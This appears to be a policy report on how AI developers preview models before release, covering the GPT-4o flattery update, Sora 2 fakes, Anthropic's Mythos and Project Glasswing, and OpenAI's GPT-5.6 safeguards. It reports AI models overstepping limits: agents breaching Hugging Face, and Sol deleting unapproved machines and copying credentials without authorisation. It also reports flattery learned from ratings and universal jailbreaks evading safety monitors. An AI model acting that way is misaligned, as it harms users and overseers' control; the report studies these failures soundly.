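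The A/B test was misleading because it relied on usage patterns, which version people preferred, and how often they gave replies a thumbs up. The update had introduced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. If a company trains a model to win approval and then tests whether users approve of it, a model that has learned to flatter will do well. Adding more users to the test would have made the result more precise but would not have corrected this bias.

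Ratings also capture only how users react in the short term. A person can enjoy being told that a bad business plan is brilliant, give the response a thumbs up, and learn a year later that the plan was bad.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites OpenAI's account as a sign that the company released the update too early. It points out that OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but its release checks included no test for it.

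OpenAI's decision to launch had some justification, though. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, notes that odd models are common during development and that testers can easily convince themselves a model is good or bad. The other checks provided something like hundreds of separate signals, and it takes courage to stop a launch because a few colleagues feel that something is wrong.

Judging whether OpenAI should have listened to its testers requires knowing how often they felt the same way about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI's account does not include that figure. Suppose testers are uneasy about 10 of every 30 updates, and 3 of those 10 would do real harm. Delaying all 10 would catch the three harmful updates but also hold up seven harmless ones. That seems worthwhile if each delay lasts a week, but not if it lasts six months.

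Instead of launching or cancelling, OpenAI could have spent a few days finding out what was bothering the testers. For example, it could have given the model the same mediocre essay twice, presented once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compared the replies. Some of its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

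OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B tests looked good. In some cases it also planned an extra "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it directly. These changes are sensible, but the promise to let judgement block a launch seems the most important, because an alpha phase would not have helped if OpenAI had still deferred to ratings.

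OpenAI also said it had learned that people had begun relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much of even a year earlier. The same degree of flattery would have mattered less if people had still been using the product mainly for homework and code. A preview in 2024 could not have properly measured the harm from flattery, because part of it came from this change in use.

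### Sora: from a tool for artists to an app for everyone

OpenAI first showed its video generator Sora in February 2024 and released a version ten months later, by which time it had many competitors, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app*. In between, red teamers and artists tried it, and some of the artists protested the arrangement.

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with a social app (*Sora 2 is here*, 2025). People could scan their own faces, make videos of themselves and let others use their likeness. The clips appeared in an endless feed like TikTok's. Artists working with the first Sora had tested a tool for making videos, without a social feed where strangers competed for attention by posting strange clips.

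The app was not supposed to produce videos of public figures who had not opted in, but users easily evaded this rule, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. They made fakes of Martin Luther King Jr. and the actor Robin Williams, and both men's daughters publicly asked people to stop. Users also made videos of copyrighted characters such as Mario and Pikachu. OpenAI cracked down on fakes of public figures, including King, Michael Jackson and the children's television host Mister Rogers, only after an outcry from the figures' estates and an actors' union, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026).

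This seems to have been foreseeable. OpenAI had worried about prominent people's likenesses since at least March 2024, when it proposed a list of forbidden voices alongside Voice Engine, and it presumably had an opt-in rule for Sora 2 because it expected people to fake celebrities. A tester could have checked the rule in an afternoon by asking for videos of a few famous people, living and dead. The dead deserved particular attention because they cannot opt in, and somebody has to decide who may do so for them.

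Testers would have had more trouble predicting the volume. Downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November 2025, and a feed spreads a successful fake to people who never asked for it. A red teamer can show that the app will make a video of King, but it takes a large audience to show that thousands of people will want one and how that affects his family. OpenAI may therefore have known about the harm but underestimated how much there would be. It may also have expected to tighten the rules once people complained, which would be easy for OpenAI but would hurt the families.

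OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, but it did not give the fakes as a reason. A spokesperson cited growing demand for computing power and the company's focus, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) noted that Sora was using a great deal of computing power. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI set developers' access to end on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. In Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026), civil-society groups criticised the lack of redress for effects that outlast the product.

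Sora may return in a different form. In October 2026 OpenAI was reportedly discussing access for a film-software start-up whose founders include the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research lead, Bill Peebles, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026). OpenAI would again be giving the model to a partner it had chosen, but this partner could customise it heavily and sell products based on it.

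### The five cases compared

The last column of the table gives the most likely reason for the gap between what the developer knew and what happened after release. These reasons are inferences, and the companies behind Bing Chat and Sora 2 might well dispute the ones given for their products.

| Case | Who used it early, and for how long | What was known before wider release | What came later | Likely reason |
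|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Four research institutions, with smaller versions public; nine months | Convincing text, propaganda after extra training, little visible misuse | Junk text in bulk, from better models | The technology needed time to improve |
| DALL-E 2 (2022) | About 400 people at first, then up to 1,000 more a week; five months until open access | Bias, and few confirmed violations | A rival model that people could run without OpenAI's controls | Rivals acted independently, as OpenAI had warned they might |
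| Bing Chat (2023) | Users in India from late 2020, then about a million testers from February 2023 | A complaint about hostile replies | Hostile replies to many testers | Microsoft did not expect long personal chats, and the complaint did not stop the launch |
| GPT-4o update (2025) | Expert staff and a small number of users; length not stated | Some testers' sense that the behaviour was off | Flattery that encouraged anger and impulsive acts | OpenAI trusted ratings that rewarded flattery |
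| Sora (2024) and Sora 2 (2025) | Artists and red teamers; ten months for the first Sora | The risk of faking public figures | Popular fakes of dead people | The opt-in rule was weak and the app had a mass audience |

Early users were best at finding harms visible in the output itself. A few researchers are enough to notice that a picture is stereotyped or that a paragraph reads like jihadist propaganda. Early users did worse with harms that depended on other people's choices. Junk text became a problem only with better models, the Stable Diffusion leak happened at another company, and the fakes on Sora 2 became a serious problem because so many people wanted to make and watch them.

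But in each of these cases, someone had identified the problem, or a similar one, before the wider release. OpenAI had written down its fears about propaganda and rivals, and had a rule against faking public figures. A user had complained about Sydney, and the GPT-4o testers had raised concerns. Some of these risks were reasonable to accept. Withholding the largest GPT-2 for another year would probably have achieved little, since others could build something similar. Launching Sora 2 with a rule that users could easily evade is much harder to defend.

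A larger group of early users would have changed little in most of these cases. This is consistent with the arithmetic of rare harms, because most of these harms were probably not rare. Reporters could reproduce Bing's outbursts and anyone could find a fake of King, which is partly why the cases became famous. A harm that affects one user in a million may leave no record connecting it to the model.

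Five cases are too few to estimate how often previews work, and these five are included because they are well documented. Scandals get documented, and so do warnings that come to light when people look for someone to blame. If a preview led a developer to fix a problem quietly, or to drop a product before announcing it, nobody outside the company could count that success.

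## What did the 2026 previews of models with strong hacking skills show?

Voice Engine's honest partners revealed little about impersonation because they never tried it. Hacking is different because a company protecting its software and a criminal attacking it both start by looking for flaws. Well-meaning partners can therefore show a good deal about what criminals could do with a model. Anthropic and OpenAI both previewed models with strong hacking skills in 2026, and learned quite different things.

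### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. In the weeks before, the company had used it to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's developers don't know about. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), every major operating system and web browser had some.

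The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model found another flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

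Anthropic feared that criminals and hostile states would soon be able to do the same. It expected other developers to build similar models before long, and it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs. So it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to defenders first. The 11 named partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them all up to $100 million in free use.

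Partners could look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, examine compiled programs without the source code, and run simulated attacks. Their main job was to fix software rather than report on the model. This was a preview only in a loose sense, because Anthropic had already ruled out making Mythos Preview generally available. It was still unclear when Anthropic could release later models of the same strength.

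### What 10,000 flaws measured

By 2 June, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

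The count, which comes to about 200 serious flaws per partner, is good evidence of what the model can do. Some of the flaws were presumably in private code that Anthropic could not have inspected by itself. The count is also directly relevant to misuse, because a thief with the same model and enough access to a bank's software might find the same flaws that the bank's engineers find using the model.

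The figure is weaker evidence of how much difference the model made. To judge that, Anthropic would need to know how many flaws the same partners would have found in the same time with older tools or a public model, and it published no such comparison. An older model may find some of the same flaws. In a later test, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find new and serious flaws in widely used systems. But the older GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe of them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. Mythos Preview found flaws that had survived for decades, which suggests that it added something, though Anthropic made those discoveries before it announced the project.

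Anthropic also reported that, in Glasswing, the bottleneck in defence had moved from finding flaws to checking that they were real, telling the software's maintainers, and fixing them. This would have been hard to learn in a laboratory. Many partners had begun using the model to write fixes and to check new code before releasing it. In this case, partners' experience led Anthropic to plan a gradual shift in its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

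This bottleneck could become dangerous. Suppose a company can fix 20 serious flaws a month and the model finds 200 in the first month. The other 180 already existed, but the company now has a list of them that criminals would want to steal. If criminals get a similar model before the company has fixed them all, they can find the same flaws themselves.

The partners could not show how attackers would behave. A bank that scans its own code does not learn which criminal groups would pay for such a model, whether they would target hospitals or small businesses, or whether they would bother with new flaws at all when stolen passwords work. Partners also had permission to be in the systems they tested, so they did not have to avoid detection as attackers would.

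### How Anthropic monitors its partners

Anthropic's current terms for Mythos models require customers, by default, to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic is also developing a system that would run automated checks on prompts and responses stored on the customer's own computers. Until that system is ready, some security customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from storing their data can keep those agreements. If one of those customers later came under suspicion, Anthropic might have no old conversations to examine.

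Monitoring is difficult here even with complete records. A request to find a way past a login page looks much the same whether it comes from the bank that owns the page or from someone planning to rob the bank. The developer therefore has to rely heavily on knowing who the customer is. That is a reason to vet partners carefully, but it also means a dishonest employee at a trusted firm could be hard to spot.

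Anthropic didn't report any misuse by partners in either of its Glasswing announcements, or describe how it had looked for any. As with Voice Engine, the lack of reported misuse doesn't show that there was none.

### From Mythos to Fable

In its June announcement, Anthropic said that it was working to make Mythos-level abilities generally available. It said this required highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet developed. About five weeks later, its public model Fable 5 was available. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just relaunched it after a US export order in June interrupted access to both Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5.

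Anthropic describes Fable as a way to release Mythos-level abilities more broadly, with safeguards that block or limit the model's performance in risky areas such as hacking and biology. Anthropic may have finished those safeguards quickly. It may also have accepted safeguards that are easier to build but turn away many honest users. In June it had said that the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise, because attackers and defenders use the same skills.

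Anthropic originally planned to test safeguards without relying on Glasswing's partners. In April it said that it would introduce and refine new safeguards with a forthcoming Claude Opus model that was less dangerous than Mythos Preview. Like the early release of GPT-2's smaller versions, this is a clever way around the problem of friendly partners, because the developer can learn from misusers while the weaker model limits the damage they can do.

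However, a serious attacker might not try very hard to unlock the weaker model, or might keep a good jailbreak secret until a stronger model came out. Some safeguards also don't transfer directly. OpenAI, for example, has to train one of its new detectors separately for each model, because the detector relies on patterns of internal activity that differ between models.

The restricted line continued through Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. In October 2026 Anthropic reorganised access into a three-tier programme that security professionals can apply to join, and Glasswing's members moved into the tier called Specialized Access. The preview has therefore become a permanent arrangement in which vetted customers get a different version from everybody else.

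Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so comparing them shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. In one test of scientific work, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. This comparison is an easy and clear way to measure how much safeguards interfere with legitimate work, and it needs no partners. But it covers only the tasks in the test, and the safeguards would presumably lower performance by far more than 0.7 points on the work of a professional hacker hired to test a company's defences.

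### What OpenAI wanted to learn about GPT-5.6

OpenAI began its preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and released it to the public on 9 July. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, and Sol is the most capable. The US government had asked for the preview, and roughly 20 organisations reportedly took part. Only selected organisations that worked with OpenAI through an account representative were eligible, according to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*.

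OpenAI wanted to learn from these partners whether its safeguards would let legitimate users "complete normal work reliably and efficiently", according to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. The safeguards might refuse a harmless request, or pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation. OpenAI planned to use the partners' feedback to reduce these blocks and delays before the wider release.

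Friendly partners are well suited to finding safeguards that block legitimate work. A security firm will notice and complain if a safeguard stops its routine scan halfway, whereas an attacker who gets past a safeguard will keep quiet. A preview is also more likely to reveal wrongful blocks than rare harms. If the safeguards wrongly blocked 1 in 1,000 legitimate requests, partners who made 100,000 such requests in a preview of less than two weeks would run into about 100 wrongful blocks. They would still miss problems that affect only kinds of work none of them does.

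OpenAI relied mainly on separate tests to assess misuse. It ran automated red teaming to find universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without the attacker redesigning them each time. This took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one standard AI chip.

The reason for this focus is that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and needing a new jailbreak for each one would soon take a prohibitive amount of effort. In OpenAI's own tests, the system that monitors conversations missed about one in five difficult examples of high-risk hacking. If an attack had to get past it five times, and each attempt was independent, the chance of success would be only about 1 in 3,600. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the attempts are no longer independent, and a method that gets past the monitor once will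 probably do so again.

OpenAI tested its best automated jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With the safeguards' blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83% of the tasks, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's skill. With blocking on, it solved 10% in the first round of testing and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The company finished that work before the partners started. It also acknowledged that no evaluation can cover every product configuration, multi-step attack or real use, and kept a team ready to deal with newly reported jailbreaks.

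### What changed in two weeks

OpenAI published one system card at the start of the preview and another, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on the day of general release. Comparing them gives some idea of what happened in between.

| | Preview, 26 June | General release, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for | The preview period | General availability |
| Automated search for universal jailbreaks | Over 700,000 hours | Over 700,000 hours |
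| High-risk hacking examples that the monitoring system caught | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| High-risk biology examples that it caught | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Detailed results from outside attacks on the safeguards | None | Tests by four private firms and the UK AI Security Institute |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability | None | Sol completed a simulated attack on a company in 7 of 10 attempts |

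The monitoring system did not get measurably better. A fall of one percentage point could easily be noise, and OpenAI does not say how many examples it used. So OpenAI must have had a reason other than a better score for changing its judgment from "sufficient for the preview" to "sufficient for everyone".

Most of the new evidence in July came from people whose job was to attack the model. Four private firms had been looking for universal jailbreaks since 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview began. OpenAI let them read the monitoring system's reasoning and see immediately how it had labelled each attempt, which real attackers could not do. The company reported that it had dealt with all their findings before launch.

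The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had similar access and also knew the exact wording of OpenAI's rules. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's skills intact. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

This is the most worrying result in either document. Automated attackers had spent the equivalent of 80 years on the problem, and OpenAI had stopped their best attack from working, yet experts then found new ones in an afternoon or so. The comparison is unfair because the institute's testers could read inside information that a criminal would have to work out by trial and error. Still, OpenAI had chosen universal jailbreaks as its main concern, and it released the model expecting that some existed. OpenAI argues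 that other safeguards, such as reviewing and banning accounts, would still make a large attack difficult.

The institute also tested Sol on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. With so few attempts, luck may explain part of the gap. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it already had access and was instructed to attack. Real networks are larger and more complicated, but this test is still better evidence of an attacker's chances than a partner's scan of its own code.

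OpenAI narrowed one of its claims between June and July, possibly because of that result. In a passage of the June card about its safety policy, it wrote that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. In the same passage in July, it wrote that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out attacks on "hardened targets" from start to finish without human help. The July wording does not cover poorly defended targets. OpenAI gave no reason for the change and kept the broader wording in the July card's introduction.

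### Did the partners change anything?

OpenAI credits the red teamers with improvements and describes how it responded to the UK institute, but it does not appear to credit the preview partners with any change. It also did not publish how often the safeguards had interrupted the partners' legitimate work, which it had set out to learn.

OpenAI said in July that Sol's hacking safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Because the comparison is with earlier models, it doesn't show that the preview led OpenAI to tighten anything between June and July. More blocking can also mean more wrongful blocking. OpenAI admitted that the safeguards could get in the way of harmless users, gave them an easy way to retry a blocked request on a less capable model, and promised improvements as it learned from real use. In effect, it left much of the question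 of wrongful blocking to be answered after public release.

The closest thing to an answer is a test of harmless biology requests, in which Sol avoided unnecessary refusals 98.9% of the time, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5. But Sol's figure is the same in both cards, so OpenAI had it before any partner started. It also covers only the model's own refusals, not the monitoring system, which was the part most likely to annoy a partner.

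The partners may well have helped in ways OpenAI did not mention. For instance, a partner's complaint about blocked code reviews may have prompted the retry option. But the published evidence suggests that the two weeks were more useful as a delay than as a preview. The delay gave OpenAI time to publish the outside testers' results and keep fixing the problems those testers found, and OpenAI could have waited two weeks without giving the model to any partners.

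### Harm outside the partners' view

A restricted preview can only limit harm if the restrictions hold. Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos despite Anthropic's controls. Each partner a developer adds is another place where this could happen. If each organisation had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, and the risk may be higher at large firms with thousands of employees and contractors.

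Adding 150 organisations to Glasswing let many more water companies and hospitals look for their own flaws, but it also gave intruders more ways to reach the model. Anthropic required the new members to meet its security requirements before they got access, which should have reduced that risk. Unauthorised access also undermines the preview as a source of evidence, because the developer thinks it is watching a vetted engineer when it may be watching somebody else. It learns what unvetted people do with the model only if it notices them.

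Harm can also happen before any partner is involved. While doing internal work for OpenAI, the company's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. No partner preview could have caught this, because the agents were working inside OpenAI's own operations. A rule requiring outsiders to test a model before release does not protect people from what the model does during development.

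OpenAI had milder warnings of this kind about GPT-5.6 Sol from monitoring its own staff's use. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and shut down work running on them. In another, it searched for hidden login credentials and copied them to a different machine without the user's authorisation, to keep a job going. OpenAI reported both cases in the card it published as the preview began, and said such behaviour remained rare but was more common than with GPT-5.5.

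Partners who gave Sol long programming tasks could have seen similar accidents, but OpenAI's staff saw them first. They used the model heavily and had a monitor checking its reasoning. For accidents like these, a developer's own employees are probably a better early sample than 20 outside firms, as long as the company limits what the agents can access in the meantime.

### The attacks that came anyway

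In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to other companies' models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen.

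In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It correctly expected more frequent attacks, but the rise began after about three months, and attackers apparently did not need a model that strong. Glasswing had measured the best model's skill, but attackers cared more about price and persistence. Marchal and colleagues found much the same pattern in their earlier record of misuse.

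Glasswing may still have prevented attacks, since its partners fixed flaws that somebody might otherwise have used, though nobody can count how many attacks this stopped. The repairs will also protect updated systems when stronger open models arrive. But if ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of the autumn's attacks, then most of them did not depend on the kind of obscure flaw that Mythos Preview is good at finding. Repairs by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation also do not protect a small firm that never installs updates.

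The resale of access also points to a weakness in vetting, because a company can check who opens an account and still not know who is using it. How well a developer handles this depends on how it runs its service over time, so a short preview with 20 well-known customers would reveal little about it.

### Are these previews publicity?

Since GPT-2, people have accused AI companies of using caution as advertising. A developer that says its model is too dangerous to sell is also saying that the model is extraordinary, and being chosen as a partner can make an organization feel important. The developer can also earn money from the preview itself. Once Glasswing's free credits ran out, participants were to pay $25 for every million tokens (words or pieces of words) they sent to Mythos Preview, five times what OpenAI later charged for Sol.

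OpenAI's behaviour in the spring supported the sceptics to some extent. While Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, to thousands of developers, according to Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly dismissed Anthropic's approach. Within a week, on 7 May, OpenAI began giving the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber to a small group of vetted security teams, as Machine Herald (2026) reported. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the newer model differently, but taking such a similar approach so soon after dismissing Anthropic's caution as unnecessary still seems inconsistent.

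The GPT-5.6 preview attracted attention. Participants included Ethan Mollick, a business professor with a large following for his writing on AI, according to *GPT 5.6 release*, by the newsletter writer ndurner. The day before the public launch, Axios reported that early reviewers were praising the model's speed and creativity, and that users on the social network X were hyping a product most of them could not yet use. Praise from people with early access is useful to a developer, whatever the purpose of the preview.

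There is also evidence that a developer can collect feedback without all this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI drew on nearly 200 trusted early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5 in April. That is about ten times the reported size of the GPT-5.6 group. The earlier, less conspicuous exercise was probably better for learning how customers would use the model.

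Anthropic essentially replies that the flaws are real and the world needs time to fix them. Outsiders can check part of this. Anthropic published technical details of some flaws that the software's maintainers had already repaired. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document without revealing its contents. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had described the flaw in April. This is much better evidence than a list of satisfied partners. Willison (2026), an outside observer, also supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

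A preview can be justified even if it is also good publicity. The 10,000 flaws needed fixing whether or not the announcement helped Anthropic sell its models. The charge that a preview is publicity matters more when a company presents the preview as a test and then publishes no results, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. OpenAI could answer that it had not wanted to hold the preview. It said at the time that such a process kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including defenders, and should not become the long-term default.

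## What does government feedback add, and what changes when a government picks the partners?

OpenAI objected mostly to the government's new role in the GPT-5.6 preview. Governments can take part before a release in three ways: officials attend briefings where a developer shows them a model and asks for their views, institutes test the model, and authorities decide who may use it and when. OpenAI was briefing policymakers about Voice Engine in 2023, and a US institute has had testing agreements with developers since 2024. The US government began controlling access only in June 2026.

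### What officials learn from a briefing

Government officials may know which elections are coming, which banks identify customers by voice, and whether anyone could prosecute a person for faking a candidate's voice. OpenAI named policymakers' feedback among its reasons for scaling back Voice Engine, and gave less credit to its partners' tests. But officials at a briefing see only what the developer chooses to show them, so they won't find a hidden flaw in a voice cloner by listening to a prepared demonstration.

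In 2026, such conversations had larger consequences. O'Brien reports that David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of technology advisers, recalled Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, coming to Washington in April and basically saying "he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Amodei's own wording may have been more careful. According to a company statement quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before launching GPT-5.6, and the government then asked for a limited preview.

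Officials who have only been briefed on a model depend on the developer's account of it. A company might exaggerate the model's abilities to impress them, or play down a weakness to avoid a delay. Officials can't tell whether it has done either until someone else tests the model.

### What a testing institute adds

In the United States, that is mainly the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it their models before public release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 deals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Center looks mainly at whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons.

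Besides getting models with reduced safeguards, the Center can draw on wider expertise than a preview partner. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* explains that experts from across the government can join its evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce. A software company in a preview could not properly judge whether a model's advice on nerve agents was sound, and it should not be asked to. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the Center's national security expertise complemented the company's own testing.

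The UK AI Security Institute's work on GPT-5.6 is the clearest published example of what a government body can find. The institute discovered jailbreaks that led OpenAI to improve the safeguards, but there is no sign that the findings affected the release date.

Private firms also found problems with GPT-5.6's safeguards, so a government isn't the only possible source of skilled attackers. A public institute's advantage is that it doesn't need the developer's fees. Developers can limit what private evaluators see, or stop using them, as AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* points out. But under voluntary agreements, a developer can also withhold a model from a government institute, as Anthropic did with the British one in September.

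AP's November 2026 report describes a US Center with little money and unstable leadership. Its annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired Collin Burns as director and pushed him out after four days, reportedly because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the Center's parent institute is now filling in. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the Center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the Center to soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

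The Center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still issues guidance. In October, it and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The advice is useful, but it doesn't include test results for particular models.

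Private results can be just as useful to the developer as published ones, and they may be more candid, since the Center doesn't have to worry about embarrassing a company or teaching criminals a jailbreak. But when the Center keeps an evaluation private, outsiders cannot tell whether it found a problem or whether the developer did anything about it.

More money and openness would not solve a technical problem in testing AI agents, which Sayash Kapoor, who studies their evaluation, described to AP. Testers have usually checked only an agent's final result, such as whether it booked the right flight. But an agent may book the right flight and still do something harmful along the way, so testers have to examine every step. There is no standard process for this yet.

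### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It takes up less than three pages of the Federal Register, and one short section covers early access to models.

| Subject | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count | A classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass the threshold | Where the threshold lies, and whether testers measure a model with its safeguards on or off |
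| Government access | Up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners | What the agencies should test, and whether they must report anything |
| Choice of partners | Developers can "collaborate" with the government to select them | Who qualifies, how many there should be, and how long they have the model |
| Compulsion | Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit | What happens to a developer that declines |

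The 30 days come before the partners' preview, although news reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release. For a developer that followed the whole process, the two stages would take 43 days if the government used all 30 and partners then had the model for 13, as they did with GPT-5.6. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July and GPT-6 Sol and Luna 75 days later, on 22 September. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), the administration had considered a 90-day review, which would have been longer than the interval between those releases.

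The order also gives the partners a different job from the one OpenAI gave its Voice Engine partners. They get early access "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", and the order does not mention asking them what is wrong with the model. It mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should get help with cybersecurity, including access to these models where appropriate. Like Project Glasswing, the government's version of a trusted-partner preview is mainly a way to let defenders use the model first, and any lessons about the model itself are secondary.

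The benchmark covers only hacking, so a voice cloner that could fool large numbers of older people would still fall well below the threshold. The order also would not have applied to fakes of dead celebrities, a chatbot that flatters people into bad decisions, or propaganda before an election. The benchmark doesn't even cover help with biological weapons, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does test for.

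The order mentions fraud in only one place, a separate section on criminal law. Under that section, the attorney general is to prioritize cases under several statutes, including those on identity fraud and wire fraud, but only against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or to commit other crimes while doing so. Using AI to imitate a grandson's voice and defraud a pensioner by phone is still a crime, but the order does not prioritize such cases.

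The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for members of Congress, describes the order as part of a shift from broad AI safety towards security. It also warns of gaps even in the area the order covers: a major developer might refuse to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

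The narrow scope has some merit. Hacking ability is relatively easy to measure, and the NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, knows a great deal about it. If officials also had to judge how a model might affect an election, they would be making decisions about political speech, and an administration could abuse that power. But people who hear that the government reviewed a model may assume that it looked at everything.

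The order doesn't mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though it tells the agencies in charge to consult its parent, NIST. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, called the absence "hard to ignore", according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). A White House spokesperson replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. But the center has no stated role in deciding which models count as dangerous, even though it has agreements to test all five companies' models.

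### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

The government began restricting models before it had finished designing the voluntary process. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had unveiled days before. The directive barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took both models offline for all users, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

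The legal basis was shaky. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even if nothing leaves the country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls those rules a strained fit here. A model's output doesn't exist until a user asks for it, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access alone is not a release. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered their weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

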